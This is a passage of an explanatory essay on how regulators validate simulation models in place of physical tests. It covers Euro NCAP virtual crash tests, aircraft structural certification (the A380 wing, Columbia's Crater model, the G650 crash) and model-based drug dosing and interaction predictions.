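The carmaker has to supply simulations of eight far-side crashes before the sled tests. Two are main cases, one based on a collision with a moving barrier and one on a collision with a pole. The other six are robustness cases, which vary the angle or raise the driver's seat. Euro NCAP picks one main case and one robustness case, one involving the barrier and the other the pole, which leaves six possible pairs. If all six were equally likely, a model that was wrong in just one robustness case would be caught one time in six, while a model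 that was wrong in most of them would usually be caught.

Because the list is public, a carmaker can still tune its model to all eight crashes despite the random selection. But it would have to run all eight sled tests to do so, and the points are deserved if the model matches all eight. A more serious limit is that real crashes are not on the list. The comparison is also looser for the robustness cases, where Euro NCAP does not apply the 30 percent limit on injury measures and checks only how far the head moves relative to the main case.

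### Simulated people

A crash dummy is a metal and rubber model of a person, so even a perfect simulation of a dummy predicts only what the dummy will do. Human body models simulate an actual body, including its bones and soft tissue, and should in time predict injuries better.

Euro NCAP already collects results from human body models. A carmaker has to simulate an average-sized man at 50 kilometers per hour in several seating positions, or its maximum score for virtual frontal crashes is halved. The results do not affect the score. Euro NCAP's *Human Body Model Simulation for Frontal Impacts* (2026) says the models are good at predicting how a body moves but are not yet a standardized way to predict chest injuries. Euro NCAP intends to make the models part of the assessment in 2029.

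A laboratory can check a doubtful prediction from a simulated dummy by running the crash with a physical one. It can't do the same for a human body model, because that would mean putting a living person through a sled test at 50 kilometers per hour. Euro NCAP can check the car model with dummies, and the human body model has to pass a separate qualification, but no one can test the two together, and the result that matters comes from the combination. An airbag model that is accurate enough for a dummy's rigid chest might not be accurate enough for a soft human one.

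Euro NCAP relies instead on traceability, which means proof that the carmaker used the approved models unaltered. After qualification, only the posture of the human body model may change. The server stores short digital fingerprints, called hashes, of the raw output files so that any later change can be detected. From 2029, Euro NCAP plans to accept only raw data straight from the software. This would prevent cheating, but an unaltered model could still predict the injury incorrectly.

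### Whether a model can be validated at all

In 1994, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in the journal *Science* that no one can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They were writing about the earth sciences, where governments relied on groundwater models to judge, for example, whether buried nuclear waste would stay in place.

Their main reason was that natural systems are open, meaning that, unlike in a mathematical proof, not all the premises are known. Nobody knows the permeability of every piece of rock between two boreholes, for example, so modelers fill in the missing values with assumptions. If the model then disagrees with a measurement, it is unclear which assumption is wrong. If it agrees, two errors may have canceled each other, or a different model might have agreed equally well. The drug model in the previous section, for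 instance, fitted the blood levels whether the enzyme removed 80 or 90 percent of the drug. It is also a logical fallacy to conclude that a model is true because its predictions came true. Oreskes and her colleagues concluded that observations can confirm a model to some degree but never establish that it is right, and that calling it "validated" misleads the public.

Engineers can accept nearly all of this, since they do not usually claim that a model is true. Euro NCAP also defines validation relative to a model's intended use, so a model can be wrong in many ways and still be valid. For example, a crash model with slightly inaccurate seat foam can reasonably be called valid if it correctly predicts where the head ends up.

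The reply is convincing if someone can measure the model's errors in its intended use. This is possible for frontal sled crashes, because a laboratory can run any of the five and has run them all in pilots, and the sled is nearly a closed system, with a known pulse and known parts. But a claim that a model is fit for its purpose is a prediction, and it needs evidence from conditions like those in which people will use the model. For nuclear waste, gathering that evidence would take thousands of years. Human body models have the same difficulty in a milder form, because the occupant is a natural system even though the car isn't. Records of injuries in real accidents are probably the best available check. They can show whether fewer people are injured in cars that score well in simulation, but not whether the simulation correctly predicted a particular person's injury in a particular crash.

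## Similarity to what has been tested, shown by aircraft structures

Even a carefully validated model is known to predict reliably only in cases similar to those tested, a range called its domain of applicability. Euro NCAP, for instance, assumes that a model validated in two frontal crashes is still within its domain in the other three. For aircraft structures, this limit is written into law, which predates the software now used for the calculations.

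### The rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, requires manufacturers of large airplanes to show that the structure is strong and stiff enough for each critical loading condition. Under section 25.307(a) of its regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Proof of structure*), they can rely on analysis only for the kinds of structure on which "experience has shown this method to be reliable," and must test all others. The Code sets nearly the same condition for large helicopters, where it also names fatigue analysis. FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), an advisory circular on ways to comply, traces the basic intent of the airplane rule to the early 1940s.

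A simple case shows why the rule asks about experience. Take the aluminum bar from the first section, stand it on end and press down on it. If the alloy yields at 300 megapascals, a bar 5 centimeters long gives way at about 300 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 30 tonnes. A bar 10 centimeters long gives way at nearly the same load. An engineer who had tested only these two might conclude that length doesn't matter and predict 300 kilonewtons for a bar of one meter. But a long bar bows sideways and collapses well before the metal yields, which engineers call buckling. If its ends are free to rotate, this happens at

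$$P = \frac{\pi^2 E I}{L^2}$$

where $E$, $I$ and $L$ are the stiffness, cross-section term and length from before. The answer is 23 kilonewtons, so the prediction is 13 times too high. More tests on short bars would not have revealed the problem, because short bars fail in a different way.

The FAA accepts some structural analysis without new tests. Standard engineering formulas often give conservative results for structures where it is clear how the load travels from part to part, and the FAA considers them reliable if the engineer understands their limits. But it considers finite-element models of complex modern structures reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them.

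### Three classes of structure

The circular asks the manufacturer to put each structure into one of three classes and to justify any choice other than "new."

| Class | Compared with designs already tested | Testing normally needed |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different design concepts or materials | Tests of large parts, or of a nearly complete airframe, to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Similar or comparable concepts and materials | Some additional tests, depending on how much has changed |
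| Derivative | Nearly identical concepts, materials and stress levels | Possibly none |

Limit load is the highest load that engineers expect in service, and ultimate load is 1.5 times as high. "Design concepts" covers a structure's details, geometry and arrangement, and the paths that loads take through it.

The FAA gives the example of a derivative airplane that is heavier than the original. If the manufacturer thickens some elements and enlarges some fasteners to support the added weight, but keeps the materials and the spacing of the parts generally the same, the original tests may be enough. If it changes the spacing of the wing ribs, it has to change its finite-element model extensively and may need new tests.

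A manufacturer can also rely on tests alone, and must do so when no reliable method of analysis exists. But if a part carries flight loads that nothing else would carry if it broke, the test loads must be higher, because the tested part may be stronger than most production parts. For metals, a factor of 1.15 is acceptable.

The classes have no numerical boundaries. To justify a classification, the manufacturer compares loads, stresses, material properties and deflections with those of the tested design, and considers how far the new stresses exceed the tested ones. The definition of "new" is slightly circular because it includes any structure whose behavior cannot be adequately predicted by analysis, which may be hard to know before testing.

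### An AI-generated lattice bracket

Suppose an airliner has a machined aluminum bracket that holds a heavy piece of cabin equipment. An AI system searches for a lighter replacement and proposes a lattice of several hundred thin struts, which the manufacturer would print in titanium. A finite-element model predicts that the lattice is as strong as the old bracket at half the weight.

The lattice is a new structure under the circular because its geometry, load paths and material all differ from those of the tested bracket. The finite-element software may have an excellent record on machined brackets, but those are solid metal. A thin strut can buckle as the long bar did, or crack at a rough spot left by the printer. EASA has a separate final memorandum on additive manufacturing (3D printing). A lattice designed by a person would also count as a new structure.

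The manufacturer would therefore test single struts and joints, then load whole brackets to limit load and compare the measured strains with the predictions, and finally load some brackets to ultimate load. Making the bracket stronger would not be enough to avoid these tests. If the bracket counts as a fitting, meaning a part that joins one structural member to another, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fitting factors* requires an extra factor of at least 1.15 when load tests have not proven its strength, but this requirement does not replace the rule on analysis. Because brackets are small, breaking a few of them costs far less than breaking a wing.

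Suppose the equipment becomes 5 percent heavier. If the manufacturer keeps the same lattice and thickens the struts slightly, the result is probably a derivative, and analysis may be enough. If it runs the search again with the new load, the AI system may return a different arrangement of struts. That bracket would be similar new structure at best, so it would need some more tests. The search is useful because it can find a new shape for every load, but each new shape also moves the design away from what the laboratory has tested. The manufacturer could restrict the search to strut sizes and joints that it has already tested to failure, though the bracket would then be somewhat heavier. The search may also favor shapes because the model is wrong about them, a problem covered in a later section.

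### Partly inside the domain

EASA's proposed memorandum on airplane structures describes three situations. In one, every case lies inside the range that tests have validated. The manufacturer physically tests a new airframe under the most critical load conditions and uses the validated model for the less critical ones. In another, the new case lies outside that range, as when a manufacturer wants to use a bird-strike model validated on metal for a composite. The manufacturer then needs new test data and probably has to change the model.

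EASA considers the remaining case, where the two ranges partly overlap, the most difficult. For example, an approved aircraft's design weight may increase, so that some of its loads exceed those in the original tests. The manufacturer and the agency then have to judge whether the designs are similar enough, which EASA acknowledges can lead to significant discussions. It suggests that a threshold could help, such as testing whenever the predicted strain exceeds 80 percent of the maximum allowed.

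EASA also warns that small changes can add up. Each version of an aircraft may be nearly identical to the one before, but the tenth may differ a good deal from the one tested in the laboratory. The manufacturer should therefore assess the cumulative effect and may have to validate the model again.

Similarity in the structure isn't enough if the model's loads are wrong. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* describes some local loads as "typically unreliably predicted" even on an airplane similar to earlier ones, and the manufacturer may have to measure them in flight. These include loads on flaps and other devices that increase lift at low speed, and loads on the tail when turbulent air from the wing shakes it.

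### Seats, where similarity has numbers

The rules for aircraft seats are more specific. The regulation for large airplanes, quoted in the FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012), lets a manufacturer replace a crash test with "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat." When the FAA proposed a comparable rule for small airplanes in 1986, it said there was not enough data for analysis to replace tests, but it worded the rule to allow this later.

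Under the FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018), mentioned in the first section, the manufacturer first crash-tests a baseline seat, typically the most critical one in a family of seats built from equivalent load-bearing components. It can then use a validated model to get changes to that seat approved. Unless the parties agree otherwise in advance, the model's peak belt forces and spine loads must be within 10 percent of the test values. The manufacturer has to run new tests if it significantly changes the material of the fittings that hold the seat to the floor, or the way they transfer load.

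The FAA also limits how much a change can reduce a part's margin of safety, which is the part's strength divided by its ultimate load, minus 1. If a critical part had a margin of 0.4 in the baseline seat, a change may reduce it by at most a quarter, to 0.3. The reduced margin should still be at least 0.1.

For the load on the spine, FAA allows for the fact that tests themselves vary. The legal limit is 1,500 pounds. When laboratories test the same cushion repeatedly, the results typically differ by about 125 pounds either way, from which FAA derives a standard deviation of 42 pounds. For 95 percent confidence that the true load is below the limit, the result has to be about 1.645 standard deviations lower:

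$$1500 - 1.645 \times 42 \approx 1430$$

The FAA therefore recommends using only models that predict less than 1,430 pounds. If a model predicted 50 pounds too low in validation with the older of two dummy types, the ceiling drops to 1,380 pounds. The ceiling does not rise if the model predicted too high.

The domain also depends on how severely the manufacturer has tested. The FAA notes that a model validated only against tests in which nothing failed or permanently bent gives little confidence that it can predict failure. A seat model may therefore match every test in a program even though its ability to predict failure, which matters most, is untested.

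### The factor of safety

A structure must carry limit load, the highest load expected, without detrimental permanent deformation. It must also carry ultimate load, which is limit load multiplied by a factor of safety of 1.5, without failure. If the limit load on a wing is 2.5 times its load in level flight, the wing must hold at 3.75 times that load.

According to EASA, factors like this one typically come from experience and not from calculations of probability, so 1.5 does not correspond to a particular chance of failure. It gives general protection against things that engineers know only roughly, including errors in their analysis. Suppose that a model underestimates the stress in a part by 10 percent, so that the real stress is 1.1 times the prediction. A severe gust then produces a load 10 percent above the expected maximum, and the metal is 5 percent weaker than specified. A part designed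 for exactly 1.5 still has a factor of

$$\frac{1.5 \times 0.95}{1.1 \times 1.1} \approx 1.18$$

The part survives, but three modest errors have used up more than half of its spare strength. EASA wants applicants to pay more attention to uncertainty when they remove conservative assumptions or reduce the tests that support a model.

The factor does not protect against a model used far outside its domain, because the error there can be any size. A factor of 1.5 would have been useless for the bar whose predicted strength was 13 times too high. The factor also does not cover damage that builds up over time. A wing that survives one extreme load in a laboratory can still crack after thousands of ordinary flights, so manufacturers test for fatigue separately.

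### The A380 wing

In February 2006, both wings of an A380 test airframe cracked at once while Airbus was loading them in France. The airframe had already withstood limit load. The wings cracked between the engines when their tips were more than 24 feet above their resting position, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006). AVweb's *Airbus Says A380 Wing Failure No Big Deal* gives the load as 1.45 times the limit, about 3.3 percent short of the required 1.5.

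The finite-element calculations had predicted the breaking point to within 3 percent, normally a very good result. But AIN reported that earlier efforts to save weight may have left no margin for error. If a model overestimates a wing's strength by 3 percent, a wing with no margin will fail the test, though one with a 10 percent margin would still pass.

Airbus did not repeat the static test of the wing, a decision that Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of its parent company EADS, announced to reporters, according to Flight International. Airbus instead added reinforcements to wings already on the production line and planned to build them into the original components later. Phil Hamblin, who led A380 wing engineering at Airbus UK, told the magazine that EASA had not yet approved the interim changes but had reviewed the company's analysis and "approved our approach." EASA certified the airplane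 in December 2006, and the case for the strengthened wing was based on analysis.

This is a reasonable use of the similarity principle because the strengthened wing was nearly identical to one that the laboratory had just broken, and the break had shown how large the model's error was at that spot. If the model predicted failure at 1.5 and the wing broke at 1.45, a simple correction would be to reinforce the spot until the model predicts failure at about 1.55. Similarly, under the FAA's later circular, the need for more testing after a failure below ultimate load depends on how well the manufacturer understands the failure and whether the test can validate the analysis.

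However, the test ended when the first part broke, so it could not show whether another part would have broken at 1.47 or 1.49. A reinforcement can also shift load onto neighboring parts. For the last 3 percent, the rest of the wing therefore depended on calculation too. Measurements from the rest of the wing up to 1.45 made a large error in those calculations unlikely, but a wing designed to minimize weight has less margin for small errors.

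The wing later had other problems, which one static test could not have settled. EASA's *Wings* (2012) reports that cracks appeared in the front spar, one of the main beams of the wing, during the fatigue test of the full airframe. AIN's *EASA Requires A380 Structural Inspection for Cracking* (2013) reports that in 2012 EASA ordered inspections of the whole fleet for cracks in the feet of the wing ribs, and that Airbus put the cost of the modifications at €260 million. After inspectors found more cracks, EASA (2025) told airlines to inspect some A380 wings sooner. Engineers hope to follow such damage with digital twins (covered in a later section), which are models of individual aircraft kept up to date with data from those aircraft.

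### Columbia and the Crater model

The damage estimate for the space shuttle Columbia was a much worse case of extrapolation. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers had to estimate the damage without seeing it. One of their tools was Crater, a formula fitted to impact tests, which predicted how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-shield tiles.

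The foam that struck Columbia was hundreds of times larger in volume than the pieces in Crater's test data. The formula still predicted that the foam could have gone through the full depth of a tile. The engineers discounted this prediction, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage from small debris in the past. They concluded that the shuttle could return safely. It broke up during reentry on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

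The engineers knew that they were outside the test data, but they wrongly assumed that the model would still err on the safe side. A model that overestimates the damage from small debris may underestimate the damage from a large piece, just as the formula for short bars did not reveal the danger in long ones.

The board that investigated the accident concluded that the foam had struck the leading edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon, not tile. When investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a leading-edge panel, it punched a large hole. Under the FAA's airplane categories, both the size of the debris and the material would have been reasons to test first.

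### The Gulfstream G650 and the case for more simulation

Physical tests have their own dangers. In April 2011 Gulfstream was testing an experimental G650 business jet at Roswell, New Mexico. The crew took off with one engine at idle to measure how the airplane would perform after an engine failure. To let the G650 use shorter runways, Gulfstream wanted a low takeoff safety speed, the speed an airplane needs to climb away safely when it is too late to stop. A few feet off the ground, the outer part of the right wing stalled, losing lift. The wingtip hit the runway, the airplane slid into a concrete structure and caught fire, and all four people aboard died.

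The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Gulfstream had not checked its takeoff speeds with a simulation or a physics-based dynamic analysis, according to Keith Button's article in *Aerospace America* eleven years after the crash. If it had, the company could have recognized that the pilots could not take off safely at the target speed.

Button's sources give other reasons to simulate more. Manufacturers typically spend 12 to 18 months on certification flights. Simulation can cover combinations of failures that would be difficult or impossible for a test pilot to fly. Flight tests are also uncertain, because wind, temperature and small imperfections in the wing affect the result. Juan Alonso, an aerospace professor at Stanford University and co-author of a NASA-sponsored guide to certification by analysis, argued that a simulation should only have to be as good as the flight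 test it replaces.

But simulations of airflow are weakest in the conditions that killed the G650's crew. Alonso said they could not yet accurately predict a wing's maximum lift near stall, when the air separates from its surface. The method designers commonly used gave results 10 to 15 percent different from a more accurate one that needed much more computation. The dynamic analysis that Gulfstream omitted was probably an easier problem, since it would have checked whether the planned speed was consistent with the forces on the airplane. The investigators' finding therefore supports running a simulation before a dangerous test, but it is much weaker evidence for canceling the test.

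### How far certification by analysis has reached

When Button wrote, the FAA accepted analysis for minor changes, such as adding an antenna that the agency had already certified on a derivative of the same airplane. Boeing's chief aerodynamicist thought simulation might eventually replace half of the physical test flights.

Progress since then has been slow. Certification by analysis had yet to arrive in June 2026, according to Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026). Markus Fischer of DLR, the German aerospace research center, said that DLR had tried it on the flaps of the Airbus A320 with certification authorities on the team, and that the results agreed with existing tests. The agreement is encouraging because EASA considers flap loads hard to predict. But the A320 has been thoroughly tested, and matching known results is easier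 than predicting them in advance.

There is also little guidance for new designs. EASA's memorandum is unfinished, and SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) is written mainly for air taxis and similar aircraft and excludes structures. EUROCAE's *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* covers how vertical-takeoff aircraft respond to the pilot, but not whether they are strong enough.

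*Reliability of Composite Analysis*, a conference abstract on composite airframes by Herman and Doeland, says EASA wants to begin by discussing fewer tests for new structures similar to those already tested, where it has approved the model with the support of earlier tests. It might later extend the discussion to other new structures. Under that plan, the lattice bracket would be among the last candidates for approval with less testing.

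Airbus is more ambitious and aims to halve testing for the A320's successor, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus Aims To Halve Testing On A320 Narrowbody Replacement*. Flight tests would still be decisive, but they would serve more to confirm what engineers expect than to explore unknowns.

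## Extending results from a tested drug to an untested use

When drug companies have tested a drug in patients and want approval for an untested dose, population or combination, they may use a model to apply the existing findings to the new use. This is called bridging. Regulators in the United States and Europe have approved new dosing schedules and written drug labels on this basis. Similarly, an aircraft maker may be able to skip a test if a new structure is nearly identical to one that a laboratory has already tested to failure.

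### The models

A population pharmacokinetic model describes how drug levels differ among patients. Its raw material is blood samples that trial participants gave at various times after a dose, along with facts such as their weight. The analyst treats the body as one or two containers that fill with each dose and slowly drain, and fits the volume and the rate of draining to the samples. A typical fit for one patient's clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each day, is

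$$CL_i = CL \left(\frac{w_i}{70}\right)^{a} e^{\eta_i}$$

where $CL$ is the clearance of a typical 70-kilogram person, $w_i$ is the patient's weight, $a$ is a fitted exponent and $\eta_i$ is whatever makes this patient different for no known reason. Once the analyst knows how widely $\eta$ varies, a computer can generate thousands of imaginary patients and put them on a schedule that no real patient has followed.

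An exposure-response model, like the fitted curve in the first section, predicts the chance of benefit or harm at a given drug level. Companies often combine it with a model that predicts blood levels from a dosing schedule, so they can predict the chance of response to that schedule.

The containers in a population model do not correspond to organs, so the model is little help in predicting the effect of a change inside the body, such as another medicine blocking a liver enzyme. A PBPK model represents individual organs. It calculates drug levels in the blood and tissues over time from the organs' sizes, blood flows and enzyme amounts, plus laboratory measurements of the drug. An analyst can then block one enzyme in the model and leave everything else unchanged. However, the model needs many inputs, some of which nobody has measured in a living person.

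### Twice the dose, half as often

Suppose patients have received an antibody at 200 milligrams every three weeks, and the company would like to give 400 milligrams every six weeks to save them hospital visits. The antibody spreads through a volume $V$ of 6 liters and has a half-life of 22 days, so the body removes a fraction $k = \ln 2 / 22$, or about 3.2 percent, each day. After several doses, the body removes as much between infusions as each infusion adds, which is called steady state. The average concentration is then

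$$\bar{C} = \frac{D}{k V \tau}$$

for a dose $D$ given every $\tau$ days. Doubling both $D$ and $\tau$ changes nothing, so the average is 50 milligrams per liter on either schedule. This holds for any volume and half-life, provided that the body removes the same fraction of the drug at high and low concentrations.

The trough, the level just before the next infusion, does change. If $r$ is the fraction of the drug left at the end of an interval, the trough is

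$$C_{\min} = \frac{D}{V} \cdot \frac{r}{1 - r}, \qquad r = 2^{-\tau/22}$$

About 52 percent is left after three weeks and 27 percent after six.

| Schedule | Average (mg/L) | Peak (mg/L) | Trough (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mg every three weeks | 50 | 69 | 36 |
| 400 mg every six weeks | 50 | 91 | 24 |

The peak is about a third higher and the trough about a third lower. Whether this matters depends on the exposure-response curve, which often has the form $C/(C_{50} + C)$. This is the share of the maximum effect at concentration $C$, and $C_{50}$ is the concentration that gives half the maximum effect. If $C_{50}$ is 1 milligram per liter, the effect at the trough falls from 97 to 96 percent of the maximum, a change no patient would notice. If $C_{50}$ is 30 milligrams per liter, the effect falls from 55 to 44 percent. Pharmacologists call the first curve flat because every concentration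 in use lies on its plateau.

Only data from patients can show which case is real, and the data are more useful if the patients received very different doses. The formula also gives a trough of 24 for 136 milligrams every three weeks. If an earlier trial gave people 2 milligrams per kilogram every three weeks, its 68-kilogram participants received that dose and had that trough. If another trial gave 10 milligrams per kilogram every two weeks, its participants had peaks above 300. The new schedule therefore stays within levels that people have already had, although none of them went six weeks between infusions.

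Data from a single dose are much less useful. Patients on the same dose differ in exposure mostly because their bodies clear the drug at different rates. Sicker patients may clear it faster, and would then have less of it in their blood and worse outcomes even if a higher dose would not have helped them.

### Nivolumab and pembrolizumab

Both of these antibodies help the immune system attack tumors. Nivolumab had been tested over a wide range of doses before anyone proposed a longer interval between them. FDA's review of the original melanoma application describes studies at 0.1 to 20 milligrams per kilogram and reports that efficacy and safety appeared to stay about the same as exposure increased. The first approved schedule was 3 milligrams per kilogram every two weeks, and regulators later accepted a fixed 240 milligrams every two weeks.

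In March 2018, FDA approved nivolumab at 480 milligrams every four weeks for several cancers, again doubling both the dose and the interval (Targeted Oncology, *FDA Grants Approval to 4-Week Nivolumab Dosing Schedule*, 2018). Because the drug's half-life is about 22 days, its trough would fall by about a fifth. *Assessment of nivolumab exposure and clinical safety* describes simulated blood levels for 3,817 patients. According to OncLive's *FDA Approves 4-Week Nivolumab Dosing Schedule*, the predicted chance of a response differed by less than 1 percent from that on the original schedule, and predicted survival at one and two years differed by between 0 and 4.6 percent. A real survival difference at the upper end of that range would matter to patients, so it matters whether the exposure-response curve is as flat as it looks.

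FDA based the approval on safety data from patients who had received 480 milligrams every four weeks, as well as on simulation, according to *Model-informed drug development approach supporting approval of the 4-week (Q4W) dosing schedule*.

Regulators disagreed about pembrolizumab. Its maker, Merck, used modeling and simulation to support its request for a dose of 400 milligrams every six weeks, the same change as in the worked example. The European Commission agreed in March 2019. FDA refused in February 2020, as Merck (2020) announced, although the company described the same modeling data as the basis for both applications.

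Merck resubmitted the applications within weeks. By then, the COVID-19 pandemic had made hospital visits risky for cancer patients. On April 28, more than five months before its deadline, FDA granted accelerated approval, under which it may require a further trial to confirm the benefit. According to FDA (2020), Merck had compared the predicted exposure with observed exposures at 2 milligrams per kilogram every three weeks, 200 milligrams every three weeks, and 10 milligrams per kilogram every two weeks. An interim analysis was now also available from a trial of the six-week schedule in melanoma patients, in which 39 percent of the first 44 patients responded.

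The 95 percent confidence interval for that response rate runs from 24 to 55 percent, and the trial had no comparison group, so it could have missed a sizable loss of effect. The patients' blood levels were probably more useful, because they directly tested the population model's prediction. The rest of the argument still depended on the exposure-response curve. It is hard to tell how much the new data changed FDA's mind and how much the pandemic did.

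### Drug-interaction labels

PBPK models are mostly used for interactions between medicines. *The Evolution and Future Directions of PBPK Modeling in FDA Regulatory Review* (Li, Sun and Zhang, 2025) found PBPK models in 65 of the 245 applications the FDA approved from 2020 to 2024. Of 116 separate uses, 95 concerned interactions. The share of approved drugs with such a model was above 20 percent in each year from 2020 to 2023, then fell to 12 percent in 2024.

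Li and colleagues describe six models from 2024, of which FDA's reviewers judged one adequate, three adequate with limitations, and two inadequate. FDA approved all six drugs, so an inadequate model led to a clinical interaction study or a more cautious label rather than rejection.

The model for deuruxolitinib, a drug for hair loss, shows how inaccurate predictions from laboratory data can be. In laboratory tests, the enzyme CYP3A4 accounted for about 87 percent of the drug's removal. If another medicine blocks an enzyme completely, the interaction formula from the section on model risk reduces to $R = 1/(1-f)$, so $f = 0.87$ implies a nearly eightfold rise in exposure. But when volunteers took the drug with itraconazole, which blocks CYP3A4, their exposure rose by a factor of only 1.27. The company then lowered CYP3A4's share in the model to 21 percent, which gives the observed 1.27, and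 assigned about 76 percent to another enzyme, CYP2C9.

The match at 1.27 is only calibration. The revised model also reproduced the doubled exposure in people whose genes give them a weak form of the enzyme CYP2C9, which is better evidence. It predicted a threefold rise in exposure with a strong blocker of that enzyme, and FDA used the model for dosing advice on the label. Nobody has explained why the laboratory result was so far off.

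FDA's reviewers most liked the model for seladelpar, a liver drug. It predicted a 3.7-fold rise in exposure with a strong CYP2C9 blocker, enough to advise against the combination. It predicted only a 4 percent rise with probenecid, which blocks proteins that carry drugs across cell membranes, but exposure doubled in a clinical study. The reviewers did not consider this error critical because the company wanted to use the model for interactions involving enzymes. For vorasidenib, a brain cancer drug, FDA accepted the model's predictions of how other medicines affect the drug, but not its predictions of how the drug affects some other medicines.

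One of the two inadequate models was for acoramidis, a heart drug that may slow the removal of other medicines. Its prediction depended on one laboratory measurement of how strongly the drug blocks the enzyme CYP2C9. If the true value were ten times lower, meaning stronger blocking, the predicted rise in the other medicine would go from more than twofold to more than fivefold. The reviewers recommended a clinical study.

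Inavolisib, a breast cancer drug, both disables an enzyme and prompts the body to make more of it, so the company needed to know the net effect on the enzyme. The company checked its model against palbociclib, a drug that the body removes in several ways. The reviewers simulated the strongest plausible increase in the enzyme, enough to halve exposure to a drug sensitive to such changes, and found no significant change for palbociclib. The model would therefore have passed the check even if it was wrong. The model in the section on model risk that fitted blood levels of a drug taken alone had a similar weakness.

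### How accurate the predictions are

The best recent audit comes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). It covers Simcyp, the program behind 80 percent of the PBPK submissions that Li and colleagues counted. Certara, which sells Simcyp, compared its predictions with published trials in which one medicine had raised the level of another by more than 20 percent. It left out the trials that it had used to adjust the models. EMA's *Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* (2025) gives the share of predictions that came close to the measured rise in exposure:

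| Prediction within a factor of | Temporary blocking (187 comparisons) | Lasting blocking (68 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 percent | 97 percent |
| 1.5 | 93 percent | 79 percent |
| 1.25 | 73 percent | 69 percent |

In temporary blocking, the medicine occupies the enzyme for a while, and in lasting blocking it disables the enzyme until the body makes more.

The traditional twofold margin is lenient. If a medicine raises exposure by a factor of 1.8, a model that predicted no interaction would still pass. The stricter margins are more informative, and more than a quarter of the predictions fell outside the strictest one. These were also well-studied drugs that Certara had worked on over about 20 years, so predictions for a new molecule may be worse.

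EMA's reviewers objected that such percentages give a trial with a handful of volunteers the same weight as a large one, so they and Certara built a statistical model of the errors from 220 trials. On average, Simcyp overestimated the rise in exposure by about 5 percent, with a scatter around that average of 18 percent for temporary blocking and 25 percent for lasting blocking. Bogdanovich, Brochot and colleagues report in *Bayesian Quantification of Bias and Uncertainty in Simcyp V19 Predictions* that if the program predicts a 1.5-fold rise, the true average rise has a 90 percent chance of lying between 1.06 and 1.91 for temporary blocking, and between 0.95 and 2.18 for lasting blocking. If a drug becomes unsafe at twice the normal exposure and the company accepts a 5 percent risk of exceeding that level, the predicted rise must be no higher than 1.5-fold for temporary blocking and 1.3-fold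 for lasting blocking.

These figures describe the average person. Simcyp underestimated the differences among people by about a factor of two, so EMA excluded predictions of those differences from its approval. A drug combination that is safe for the average person could still harm the people who respond most strongly.

EMA qualified the program for three uses, so companies can cite its track record without proving it again each time. All three require a clinical interaction trial. In one, the company has tested its drug with a strong blocker of an enzyme and uses the program to predict the effect of weak and moderate blockers. The other two start from a trial of the drug's effect on a very sensitive medicine and predict its effect on less sensitive ones. In each case the trial measures the largest effect, so the predicted effect must lie between zero and that measurement. Aircraft makers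 similarly test the most critical load and calculate the others.

EMA's qualification explicitly excludes predictions made without any clinical interaction study, so it would not cover the company in the earlier example, which wanted to skip its antifungal trial and put a dose on the label. It also excludes interactions that involve transport proteins or an increase in enzymes, where the seladelpar and inavolisib models went wrong. It applies to version 19 of the program and does not automatically extend to later versions.

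### How often regulators accept them

*Current Use of Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic modeling in New Medicinal Product Approvals* (Paul et al., 2025) reviews 95 applications to European regulators for drugs approved in 2022 and 2023. Of these, 25 included PBPK models, with 65 intended uses in total. Regulators did not consider most of the models qualified for those uses.

Part of the reason was that EMA's guideline requires a program to be qualified before its results can support a decision, and no program was qualified until 2025. According to Certara (2025), many companies had their interaction predictions rejected for this reason. Such rejections are weak evidence about whether the predictions were correct, so the acceptance rate may rise now that Simcyp is qualified. It was still the only qualified program at the time of an October 2025 workshop that EMA (2026) summarized. A research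 consortium reported there that 65 percent of European procedures with such models had addressed uncertainty only briefly, and that the methods were adequate in 46 percent of those cases.

Setting doses for children is a harder test of bridging, because a small child's organs and enzymes are still maturing. *Usage and regulatory acceptance of PBPK models in paediatric drug applications* (Yu, Ursino and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 cases from EMA's published assessments and rates each by model influence.

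| Model influence | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 2 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 |
| High | 3 | 5 |

The pattern is consistent with M15, though the numbers are small and the researchers assigned the ratings afterward, from public documents. Six of the accepted models only helped choose a dose for a study in children. EMA accepted only two models that extended a dose to children without any measurements in children. The main stated reason for rejection was a lack of data to evaluate the model. Four rejected cases did have blood levels from the right age group, so having some data is not always enough.

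### A generic gel

Diclofenac gel relieves the pain of arthritic joints. A company that wants to sell a generic version has to show bioequivalence, meaning that its product delivers the drug to the site of action at the same rate and to the same extent as the original. For a tablet, the company can usually show this by measuring blood levels. But a gel works in the joint under the skin, where samples are difficult to take.

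FDA therefore recommended a blood-level study in healthy volunteers and a clinical trial in people with arthritic knees. The trial is costly and not very sensitive, because the gel has a modest effect and many patients improve on a placebo. Two noticeably different gels could produce similar results.

On May 16, 2019, FDA approved a generic gel whose maker had done the blood-level study but not the clinical trial. *Physiologically‐based pharmacokinetic modeling to support bioequivalence and approval of generic products* (Tsakalozou, Babiskin and Zhao, 2021), an account by FDA scientists, describes this as the first generic approval supported by a PBPK model. The company measured the acidity, thickness and droplet size of its gel and the brand-name gel. Its model simulated how the drug passes through the layers of the skin into the joint, and compared the two gels in virtual people.

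The model overpredicted total exposure in the blood by about 75 percent for both gels. Its predictions for the tissue under the skin did not agree with the few published measurements, and Tsakalozou and colleagues considered the model only partially validated. FDA then refined it with public data.

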